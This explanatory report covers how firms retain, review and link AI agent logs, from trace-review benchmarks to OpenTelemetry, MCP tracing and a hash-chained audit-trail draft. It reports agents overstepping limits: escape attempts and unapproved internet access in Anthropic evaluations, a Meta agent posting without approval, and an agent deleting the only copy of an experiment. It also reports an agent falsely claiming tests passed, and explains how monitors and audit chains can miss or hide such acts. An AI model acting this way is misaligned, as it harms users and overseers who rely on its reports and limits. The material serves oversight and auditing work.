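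A company can reduce this risk by stopping all routine deletion when it begins an investigation. If a company with a six-month retention period had done so on 23 July, it would have kept everything from 23 January onwards. The stop should cover runs that nobody yet suspects, because Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its first search had left out.

Keeping records for a year would have been long enough for every case here, with some months to spare. But known cases probably understate how long failures stay hidden, because a company that has deleted its old records is unlikely to discover an incident from that period. The law also sets minimum retention periods for some systems, but these may not match how long failures take to find.

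Keeping everything for a year is expensive and stores personal data for longer. If a firm keeps only some full records, those of actions that change outside systems are the most worth keeping. Compact records, such as the network addresses each agent contacted, may not be enough to identify incidents once the full transcripts expire. In Anthropic's wider search, traces of internet access narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, but Claude had to read those transcripts to find four incidents. With only the addresses, Anthropic would have had little means of telling which of the 9.2 million contained incidents.

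### Why storing a log does not shorten detection

Anthropic had the January transcript for at least six months before anyone found the incident in it. A ten-year retention period would have preserved the evidence for longer, but Anthropic would not have learned of the incident any earlier. Detection depended on when somebody searched, and the first search began because another company had disclosed an attack.

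If a program reads every log at fixed intervals and recognises the failure, it finds the failure within one interval, and after half an interval on average. A weekly review would find a failure after three and a half days on average, plus the time the review takes. For the invented shop's rejected refund, checking the logs daily and keeping them for 30 days would be more useful than keeping them for two years without reading them.

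Anthropic has since started doing some of this review while evaluations are running. Its new monitor checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access before a tool call runs. If it finds either, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says this kind of monitor reliably catches the behaviour in its recorded incidents, although it built the monitor after finding most of them. The company has also asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously. The UK institute is adding real-time monitoring to its own evaluations.

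Even with such monitors, a firm should keep logs through several reviews, because one review can miss a failure. If each monthly review independently caught 70% of failures, 30% would remain after one month and about 3% after three (0.3³). In practice, the same search tends to miss the same failures each time. A later review should therefore draw its list of runs from another source, such as the bills for model use, which may include runs the earlier search left out.

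## How well reviewers find failures in outputs and logs

In a March 2026 incident at Meta, an engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and after an employee followed it, company and user data were open for almost two hours to employees without permission to see them. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, using Meta's internal incident report.

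An AI agent at Meta posted an answer that only the person who requested it should have seen, according to The Verge's report *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), which is available in the AI Incident Database. Another employee acted on the post, and Meta rated the resulting incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that the post was labelled as AI-generated, but the label did not prevent the mistake.

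Nobody approved the agent's post, and the employee who followed its advice did not verify it adequately. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the incident would not have happened if that engineer had known better or done "other checks". Clayton also said that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, omitting that it published the answer without permission. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified causes, so the missing checks may not fully explain the incident. There is no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access.

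### What output review and log review can each reveal

At Meta, an expert who checked the agent's answer could have spotted the bad advice, and someone who didn't understand the technical question could still have seen from the log that the agent had posted without approval. The agent's log would not have shown the change that exposed the data, because a person made it.

Other failures divide in a similar way:

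| Failure | What the output shows | What the agent's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reports that all tests passed, but never ran them | A plausible report | No test command |
| The shop's agent misreads a delivery date and refuses a valid refund | A wrong refusal, if the reviewer knows the date | Only permitted actions |
| An agent deletes someone's only copy of a file to finish its task | A finished task | The deletion |
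| An agent sends a correct answer without the required approval | A correct answer | A message with no approval |
| A payment provider accepts a refund and rejects it overnight | A polite confirmation | An accepted refund |

The missing tests are the easiest of these to find, because a program can search the log for a test command. It should check that the command ran after the agent's last code change and that it succeeded. It should also check which tests ran, since an agent that ran three of 40 tests could truthfully write that every test it ran had passed.

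A program that checks permissions would miss the wrongly refused refund, because the agent was allowed to read the order and the refund rule and to write to the customer. A reviewer would have to compare the answer with the delivery date to find the mistake. Neither kind of review would catch the rejected refund, so the shop still needs the daily comparison with the provider's books.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar deletion in a real test run. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. This destroyed the only copy of an experiment and weeks of computation, but the run still counted as solved because the project worked. The log recorded the deletion, though a reviewer would also have needed to know what was in the directory to recognise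 the damage.

### Early tests of trace review

A reviewer can miss a failure even when the log contains evidence of it. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people mark the errors in a set of traces and then asking AI models to find those errors.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 traces from agents that searched the web for answers or fixed software bugs. The paper is from Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors, noting the location and type of each. Eight AI models then received the raw traces and a list of error types.

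The strictest score, joint accuracy, required a model to identify both a failure's location and its type. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 18.3% on the web searches and 5.0% on the bug fixes. Its scores for location alone were much higher, at 54.6% and 23.8%. The joint score therefore understates how useful the models would be to someone who only wants to know where to look.

Some of the errors were also minor. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up about 42% of the total, and the annotators rated about 44% of these as low in impact. In one such case, an agent meant to list a project's files printed only the first 20 characters of the list. A model that missed such errors might still catch a deleted database, but readers can't tell this from the overall score.

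Three of the eight models could not process the bug-fixing traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens and exceeded the models' input limits. Giving a model more time to reason helped it locate errors. OpenAI's o3 found 53.5% of the error locations in the web searches at its highest reasoning setting and 33.1% at its lowest.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of agents that had failed to answer a question. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 such teams. A reviewer has to name the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong.

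The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest step where correcting the action, and adjusting the later steps to follow from it, would have made the run succeed. Three experts read the logs and judged which step met this definition.

GPT-4o then tried to find the same step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time on average.

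That average includes trials in which GPT-4o knew the correct answer to the team's question. A monitor in real use often doesn't know it. Without it, GPT-4o found the right step this often:

| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 6.9% |

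All three methods did worse than guessing on the automatically generated teams' logs, which had at most ten steps. Two of the methods beat guessing on the hand-built team's longer logs, but the scores of all three fell to nearly zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

Results were better when an approximate location was enough. On the hand-built team's logs, the model that read everything at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time, which would save a person some reading. All three methods also identified which agent on that team made decisive errors most often. A firm could therefore use such a reviewer to decide which agent to repair first, even if the firm couldn't trust its verdict on any single run.

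### Results with models from 2026

Newer models still often fail to locate the first mistake in a long run. Rahman and colleagues tested six, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on runs in software engineering and computer use. No model found the first mistake in more than 26.8% of the software engineering runs or 32.3% of the computer use runs, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which might do better, but the larger models among the six had no clear advantage.

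These percentages are not comparable with the 2025 ones because the tasks and definitions differ. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it is a decision that changes something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the run away from any path that could still succeed. A reviewer therefore has to work out what the agent knew at each step.

The first mistake matters because it often leads to later ones. After a wrong step, the next step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong than after a correct one. Agents completed the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Invalid actions, such as a command that fails, were the most common errors, but most resulted from earlier faults in reasoning or planning. A reviewer who stops at the first error message may therefore miss the fault that caused it.

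*TrajAudit* (2026) found the same difficulty in a tool for diagnosing coding agents. The tool located 19 to 26% of decisive errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the underlying model, and 54 to 57% of those near the middle. An error near the middle follows correct steps that the tool can compare it with, but after an early planning error the entire run may look consistent.

Breaking the review into smaller checks seems to help more than switching to a newer general model. *AgentRx*, by Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), first derives rules that a run should satisfy, then checks each step against them and records every violation with its evidence. A model then uses this list to choose the critical step. On 170 failed runs, the method improved accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work, a relative gain that would raise an accuracy of 20% to 35%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026)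 found that using GPT-5.1 as the underlying model did not consistently improve accuracy across the methods it compared.

A small model trained for the job can also do better than a large general one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it found first mistakes more accurately than the six larger models. Using Scout to choose the best of several attempts by an agent also raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. This works only when the agent can safely try the same task several times. The invented shop could use it to choose among five draft emails, but not among five refunds that its agent had already issued.

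A trained reviewer may work poorly on agents unlike those it learned from. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports that its system found the exact step of the failure in 82% of runs from tasks it had not seen in training. On runs from unfamiliar agent frameworks (the software on which developers build agents), its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% that always guessing the last step would have scored. When each of the eight frameworks counted equally, the system averaged 55.0%, and it beat a rival tool on seven of them. Still, a firm that buys a log reviewer should test it on its own agents' traces before relying on published accuracy figures.

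Small differences between products in such tests may also be due to chance. *CatchBench* (2026) compared eight AI reviewers on 126 cases, and their scores were too close for the highest scorer to be clearly better than the others. With 126 cases, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way.

Who&When and *AgentRx* are also limited as tests of monitoring because they contain only failed runs, so the reviewer already knows that something went wrong. A company's monitor has to decide whether anything went wrong, and most of the runs it reads will be fine. Rahman and colleagues found that this decision was easier for the six models than locating the first mistake, but every model was biased towards either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures.

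### What human reviewers can and can't do

These experiments show how long careful review takes and how often experts disagree. Because people wrote the answer keys, the results can't show how often a human reviewer misses a failure.

Zhang and colleagues report that their three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours annotating the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three resolved some disagreements only by discussing them. While annotating, they checked the websites an agent had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

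*TRAIL* required annotators to mark every error. The first reading took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, and four rounds of verification brought the total to about two hours. In the bug-fixing traces that the researchers rechecked, they changed 25 entries, or 5.6%. Only about a fifth of the entries in all the bug-fixing traces contained an error, so one would expect roughly 84 faulty entries in the rechecked group. The number of changes is nearly a third of that.

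Rahman and colleagues had two reviewers mark each run independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *a* is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on the step at which it occurred.

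By this formula, a kappa of 0.73 means that the annotators agreed in at least 73% of cases. The best model chose the annotators' step in less than a third of runs, so the annotators agreed with each other much more often than any model agreed with them. But they had a purpose-built tool and a third person to settle disputes, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Employees reading agent logs between other duties would probably agree less often.

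Models can agree with people about the overall quality of a run while missing its errors. Deshpande and colleagues had models and people rate each trace for reliability, security, following instructions and planning. For the web searches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, but the model located only 20% of the errors. Even this agreement is doubtful, because every model tested had a perfect correlation with people on security, including one that located no errors. For the bug fixes, the paper reports a correlation of 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four ratings but an average of 0.817, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

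A reviewer also needs to understand the work. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. When a monitor flags a rejected applicant, someone has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated, and a person trained only to sort alerts can't do that. Similarly, people at Meta needed to know whether the advice was correct, not just that it came from a bot.

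### How many outputs to sample

Few firms can afford 27 minutes for every run, so reviewers usually read a sample. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty and a reviewer picks *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one faulty output is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one output in 500 is faulty, a reviewer who reads 200 outputs has a 33% chance of finding a faulty one. She would need to read 1,497 to have a 95% chance.

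| Outputs reviewed | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 33% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,497 | 95% |

A quick approximation for 95% is to divide three by the share of faulty outputs, which here gives 1,500. Conversely, if a reviewer finds no faults in 200 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 200, or 1.5%. A manager who reads that the review found no problems should therefore ask how many outputs it covered.

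The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 70%, her chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 200 outputs drops from 33% to 24%, and she would need to review 2,139 outputs for a 95% chance. The formula also assumes that the sample is random. If the reviewer always takes Monday's first 200 runs, she will never see a fault that occurs only at weekends.

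Sampling limits how soon a firm can learn of a failure. If the shop's agent produces one faulty email in 500 and the shop reviews 200 random emails a week, it needs eight weeks to have at least a 95% chance of finding one. That delay is acceptable for awkward wording, but far too long if the agent is sending customers' addresses to strangers.

Sampling is close to useless for finding very rare failures. Suppose 10 runs out of 100,000 are bad. A reviewer would have to read about 26,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad run, and she would still miss most of the ten. A firm that wants to find such failures needs a program that checks every run.

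### Why most alerts can be false

When bad runs are rare, a monitor that checks every run can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 9 or 10 bad runs and about 1,000 good ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is then genuine, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of runs correctly.

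In general, if *b* is the share of bad runs, *s* the share of bad runs the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are genuine is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With these numbers, it is 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed 27 minutes per log. At that rate, one person would need more than 11 working weeks to review the thousand alerts. Dismissing an obvious false alarm is quicker than finding the exact step that caused a failure, but even at five minutes each, the alerts would take two working weeks.

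The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the catch rate. A monitor that caught all ten bad runs would still produce the thousand false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, and one alert in 11 or 12 would be genuine.

This problem may not show up in a vendor's test if bad runs are common in it. On a test set in which half the runs are bad, 99% of the same monitor's alerts would be genuine. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary runs and use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect from her own number of runs.

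Published false-alarm rates may be no better than the hypothetical 1%. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a monitor that watches teams of agents during a run. It raised false alarms on 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%. At that rate, 99,990 good runs would produce almost 2,400 false alarms. Because the estimate rests on only 169 safe runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

One of the monitor's false alarms came when an agent checking a calculation wrote that the answer was wrong. One step later, the agent redid the calculation and found that the answer was right. Waiting for that step would have avoided the false alarm, but if the step had been a payment, waiting could have been costly.

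Too many false alarms also make people worse at noticing real ones. Srikumar and Nguyen say that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. These figures are from cybersecurity, not from reviewing AI agents, but a reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms about refunds will probably read the next alert less carefully.

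### Second reviews and sampling by risk

A firm can reduce the number of alerts that reach people by adding a second review, as OpenAI does with its staged system. Suppose a more capable model rereads the flagged runs, keeps 90% of the genuine alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones:

| | Genuine alerts | False alarms | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
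| After the second review | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

The second review cuts the number of alerts people have to read from more than 1,000 to about 59, of which roughly one in seven is genuine. At 27 minutes each, reading them takes less than a week's work. But the system finds on average 8.6 of the ten bad runs instead of 9.5, because the second review can wrongly dismiss a real failure and can't recover one that the first monitor missed.

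The two reviewers may also make the same mistake, such as believing an agent's claim that it is working in a simulation. The second reviewer should therefore have evidence that the first did not have, such as the payment provider's books. The firm can check the second reviewer by having a person read a random sample of the alerts that reviewer dismissed.

Some alerts don't need a model's judgement. A rule that holds back the shop's refunds above €50 until someone approves them will raise a false alarm only if an approval record is wrong or late. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that firms can't replace monitoring with such restrictions, because on their own they work only for failures someone has predicted. Requiring approval before posting would have stopped Meta's agent from publishing its answer, but it would not have made the advice correct.

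Firms can also choose which runs to review by how much harm a mistake could do. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring an agent that does compliance checks on loans more heavily than one that summarises meetings. Suppose the shop has 10,000 runs a week, and 500 of them change an order or move money. Eight of those 500 are faulty, as are 12 of the other 9,500, and reviewers have time to check 500 runs.

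| Reviewers read | Faulty runs found among the 500 | Faulty runs found among the 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 runs at random | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 400 of the 500 and 100 of the rest | 6.4 | 0.1 |

These are averages for one week, and they assume that the reviewers recognise every fault. Sampling by risk finds 16 times as many of the faults that move money or change orders. But the reviewers would need about eight weeks on average to find the first fault among the other runs, so the firm has to be sure that those runs are low-risk.

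Meta's agent shows how that judgement can go wrong. It changed no systems itself, and the harm came when a person acted on its answer to a question. A firm that ranked agents by what their tools can change would probably have placed it near the bottom. A better ranking would also consider who relies on an agent's output and whether they check it before acting. The shop might then review advice about repairing a faulty kettle as closely as it reviews refunds.

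The shop still needs to sample some low-risk runs at random, because the ranking may be wrong. It should keep those results separate when it estimates how often its agents fail. In the example, reviewers find about 6.5 faults in 500 runs, which suggests a failure rate of 1.3%, although the true rate is 0.2%. To correct for this, the shop can calculate the rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of all runs.

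## A common record format: OpenTelemetry and the proposed agent audit trail

A reviewer can check a run only if she can put its records together, which is hard when several systems took part. Suppose a customer asks the invented shop for a new kettle instead of a refund. The refund agent passes the request to a second agent, which manages stock, and the stock agent changes the stock database. The three logs might describe that moment like this:

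| | Refund agent's log | Stock agent's log | Database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11:20:05 | 10:20:08 UTC | 11:20:03 |
| Name of the stock agent | stock-agent-01 | assistant_17 | svc_stock |
| Order | 5519 | A-5519 | 88213 |
| Request identifier | 7802-c | req_9f2 | 400172 |

Each log may be complete, but no value appears in all three. The reviewer can convert the stock agent's time by adding an hour, but the database still seems to have changed the stock two seconds before the refund agent asked for the kettle, because the database's clock is slow. If the shop handles one order an hour, she can still work out which lines belong together, but at several orders a second she would have to guess.

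### How OpenTelemetry links the steps of a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies software and common field names for recording what programs do. It links the steps of a run as follows:

1. The system that first receives a request creates a random trace identifier.
2. Each step, such as a call to a model or a tool, produces a span, which is a record with its own identifier, a start time and an end time. Every span also contains the trace identifier.
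3. Each span except the first contains the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it.
4. When one system calls another, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of the span making the call. The receiving system copies both into its own span.

The two identifiers travel in a short line of text called traceparent. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification for a common way to connect agents to tools, gives this example:

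00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The first two digits are the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the calling span. The final 01 means that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace.

Parent links also show the order of events when clocks are out of sync. If the stock agent's call is the parent of the database's span, the call came first, even if its timestamp is later. The shop still needs accurate clocks to measure how long a request took to travel between systems.

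OpenTelemetry lets a firm record only a sample of its traces. Sampling suits telemetry because one request in a hundred is often enough to estimate the average response time. An audit log sampled at that rate would leave out 99 of every 100 refunds, so the firm should record every run that can change something.

### Fields for agents and tool calls

Linked records are easier to search if every system uses the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for agents' steps, including these:

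| Content | Field | When software should record it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of step, such as invoking an agent or executing a tool | gen_ai.operation.name | Always |
| Agent's identifier, name and version | gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.agent.version | When available |
| Conversation | gen_ai.conversation.id | When available |
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | When available |
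| Model that answered | gen_ai.response.model | Recommended |
| Tool's name | gen_ai.tool.name | With every tool call |
| Tool call's identifier | gen_ai.tool.call.id | Recommended |
| Tool call's parameters and result | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, gen_ai.tool.call.result | Only if the user switches it on |
| Standing instructions and messages to the model | gen_ai.system_instructions, gen_ai.input.messages | Only if the user switches it on |

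With the default settings, a trace would therefore omit the amount of a refund, as Cowork's default export does. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says these settings leave out prompts and responses because they routinely contain personal data. This is sensible for telemetry that many engineers can read. A firm that wants to use the traces as an audit log has to turn on content capture and restrict who can see the content.

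There is also no agent field for a person's approval or for the customer the agent is acting for. The shop would need to add its own fields for both and use the same names in every agent.

All the agent fields have the status "Development", which means that OpenTelemetry may still rename or redefine them. Version 1.37 of the conventions already replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. OpenTelemetry told makers of existing tools not to switch to newer names by default, so that customers' searches would keep working. Two agents can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same information, and a search for gen_ai.provider.name will miss every agent that still uses the older name.

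The names may stay unsettled for some time. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August. OpenObserve describes the conventions for chats as mature, but OpenTelemetry's page marks those as Development too. Arthur, another vendor, describes a rival set of names, OpenInference, as purpose-built for language models and agents.

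None of this is a good reason to wait, because a firm can convert field names later but can't recover a link it never recorded. The firm should store the version of the conventions with each span and keep a table that maps old names to new ones.

### One request through two agents and a database

Suppose the stock agent reserves 40 kettles for the customer instead of one. If every system passes on the trace identifier, the run leaves five linked spans:

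| Span | Parent | Recorded by | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Refund agent | Handles customer 2207's message |
| B | A | Refund agent | Asks the stock agent for a replacement |
| C | B | Stock agent | Handles the refund agent's request |
| D | C | Stock agent | Calls the database |
| E | D | Database | Reserves 40 kettles |

An investigator who finds the strange reservation in span E can follow the parent spans back to the customer's message. If the shop records the content of each call, she can also see where the number 40 first appeared. The stock agent made the mistake if the refund agent asked for 1 in span B, but it only carried out a bad request if the refund agent asked for 40.

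If the stock agent ignores the identifier it receives and creates a new one, spans A and B form one trace, and C, D and E form another. The investigator can then follow the reservation back to the stock agent but no further, so she can't tell which customer or agent it was for. Someone who starts from the customer's complaint sees a request to the stock agent and a successful reply, but not the reservation of 40 kettles.

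Neither trace looks damaged, and both agents would count as fully logged in the shop's coverage figures. The investigator could try to match the traces by time. If the stock agent receives one request a second and the clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, she has about five possible matches for each reservation.

If the break were between the stock agent and the database instead, the trace would show the stock agent's call, but the database would record the change under svc_stock, an account that other programs might share.

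The shop can look for broken links by searching for spans without a parent in systems that never start work themselves. If the stock database should only act on requests from agents, a reservation without a parent means a link broke or someone changed the database directly. The shop has to make an exception for scheduled jobs, which are supposed to start their own traces.

Even an unbroken link doesn't prove who started the work. The receiving system copies whatever identifier arrives, so a faulty or malicious program could attach its request to another customer's run. The shop should therefore also record the credential each caller used.

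### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's software, called the client, sends requests to a server that offers tools such as a stock database. A trace can break at this hand-off between client and server.

The privacy association IAPP published Duraphe's analysis, *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, on 30 September 2026. Duraphe credits MCP's latest release with letting IT departments decide centrally which agents may reach which systems. But he warns that the protocol "lacks built-in tracing and logging standards", so a firm may be unable to find out what an agent did and who authorised it.

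The specification of 28 July 2026 supports the criticism of logging more clearly than the criticism of tracing. There is now a standard way to pass on a trace, because the specification reserves three names for trace information, including traceparent, and sets the format of their values. But the format applies only "when present", so a client can leave the identifier out and a server can ignore it.

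Agreeing on field names is still useful. The Model Context Protocol's accepted proposal for these fields notes that traces would break if one developer wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents the change as a way to follow a single request across software development kits, gateways and later calls, but this works only if each of those systems takes part.

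Whether client and server traces are joined depends on the software. Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, a vendor's guide, explains that they are separate by default and that developers have to pass trace information between client and server to join them. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says that the official Ruby kit delivers the trace identifiers unchanged, but the developer must connect them to a tracing program. A proposed change to the Python kit by the developer Kludex (2026) sends and reads the identifiers, but it records nothing until the user sets up OpenTelemetry. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to modify the internals of version 1 of the Python kit to link servers' records, but version 2 passes the identifiers by itself. A shop that upgrades its agent but not its stock server could therefore still lose the link.

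Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks as deprecated the protocol's feature for sending diagnostic messages from a server to the client. It recommends using OpenTelemetry or the server's ordinary error output instead, though the feature will remain for at least 12 months. The documentation for the protocol's Python kit adds that "nothing in-protocol replaces it."

The loss matters little for auditing. A server could send these messages only if the client asked for them, and even then it did not have to. The messages also went to the agent's side, which is the wrong place to keep the only evidence of what the agent did.

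Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the July release would also drop the session identifier that earlier versions sent with requests, which may cause more trouble. A firm that used that identifier to match its client and server logs needs another one, and the trace identifier is the obvious replacement. Clients should still send their name and version with each request, but the protocol doesn't verify either, so any program could call itself refund-agent-03. The specification warns against relying on the name or version for security decisions.

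The release also makes it easier to keep a log outside the agent. Requests over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a server that all requests pass through) can record which tool an agent called without reading the rest of the message. The gateway would still have to read the parameters to record the amount of a refund.

### The proposed agent audit trail

OpenTelemetry links records but does not stop anyone from changing them afterwards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that would reveal such changes. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and not a standard. Its August 2026 revision expires on 19 February 2027, and people may cite it only as "work in progress", according to the notice on its first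 page.

Each record must have 12 fields:

| Required field | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id | Unique identifier of the record |
| timestamp | Time, with its difference from UTC |
| agent_id | Lasting identifier of the agent |
| agent_version | Version of the agent's software |
| session_id | Identifier of the run |
| action_type | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event |
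| action_detail | Details that depend on the type, such as the tool's name |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| trust_level | How well others have verified the agent's identity, from L0 to L4 |
| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote this before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id | Identifier of the previous record |
| prev_hash | Hash of the previous record |

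The draft uses "parent" differently from OpenTelemetry, to mean the previous record in the run, even if that record had nothing to do with the current step. The draft has no field for an OpenTelemetry trace identifier, but the shop could add one to action_detail, where other software should preserve fields it doesn't recognise.

Links between agents are less settled. When an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and the original session must refer to the new one. But the draft's delegation fields don't include one for the new session's identifier. Two developers could follow the draft and still put that identifier in differently named fields, which a common format is meant to prevent.

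The record_phase field improves on a log of only completed actions. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record of the decision before any payment or other external change, and says a second record should follow with the result. A blocked attempt to refund €840 would therefore have its own record.

The field is still only a claim about when the recorder wrote the entry. In the draft's example, a record marked as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds. Either the recorder wrote the record after the check or it added the duration later. A timestamp from an outside authority, which the draft makes optional, would help to establish when an entry was written.

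To protect privacy, the draft also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit trail. The trail stores only a hash of a tool call's parameters, so an auditor couldn't check the shop's €50 rule from the required fields alone. The shop would need to keep the parameters in a separate protected system and link them by record_id, which the draft allows.

Hashing protects short values less well than the draft suggests. Someone who knows all the hashed data except the amount can find it by hashing each possible amount and comparing the results, although the draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. An ordinary computer can try all 100,000 amounts from €0.01 to €1,000 in about a second. The organisation therefore still needs to control who can read the audit trail, even with the separate system.

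Processing time and storage are unlikely to be the main obstacles. Sharif estimates that a signed record takes about two milliseconds to produce and occupies at most about 2,000 bytes. If the shop's 10,000 weekly runs each make four tool calls, with two records per call, they produce up to about 160 megabytes a week, or just over eight gigabytes a year. Storing the full parameters and messages would take more space.

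### A hash chain with three refunds

A hash chain makes each record's hash depend on everything before it. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

H is a hash function. The draft uses SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 64 characters. A much simpler function shows how the chain works. To get each new hash, multiply the previous one by 31, add the refund in euros and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 7, three refunds give:

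| Record | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20 | 31 × 7 + 20 = 237 | 237 |
| 2 | €84 | 31 × 237 + 84 = 7,431 | 431 |
| 3 | €35 | 31 × 431 + 35 = 13,396 | 396 |

To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation and compares her results with the stored hashes.

| What happened | What the auditor calculates | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed record 2 to €48 | 395 for record 2, but the log has 431 | Yes |
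| Someone removed record 2 | 382 for record 3, but the log has 396 | Yes |
| The agent made a fourth refund of €60 and nobody recorded it | 237, 431 and 396, as stored | No |
| Someone removed record 3 | 237 and 431, as stored | Only if she has 396 from elsewhere |
| Someone changed record 2 to €48 and recalculated the later hashes | 395 and 280, as stored | Only if she has 396 from elsewhere |

With the simple function, it is easy to alter a record without changing its hash. For example, changing €84 to €1,084 leaves the hash at 431, because only the last three digits count. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same hash.

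The draft arranges the chain slightly differently, with each record storing the hash of the whole previous record, including the hash stored there. A change to record 2 therefore shows up when the auditor checks record 3. But someone could alter the last record without breaking the chain, because no later record contains its hash. An optional digital signature would reveal that change unless the person who made it also had the signing key.

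### Where to keep the last hash

The shop can protect the end of the chain by regularly copying the latest hash to a place that the people and programs running the agent can't change. If someone then deletes record 3, the log's last hash is 431 but the copied hash is 396. The draft similarly recommends closing each session with a final record that contains a summary hash, which the firm should also store in a separate system.

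A missing final record is a weaker warning, because it could mean either that someone deleted the end of the log or that the agent crashed before writing one. Under the draft, monitoring systems are to add a substitute record that gives the cause as crash recovery. If the shop's software did this automatically, a deliberate deletion would look like an ordinary crash.

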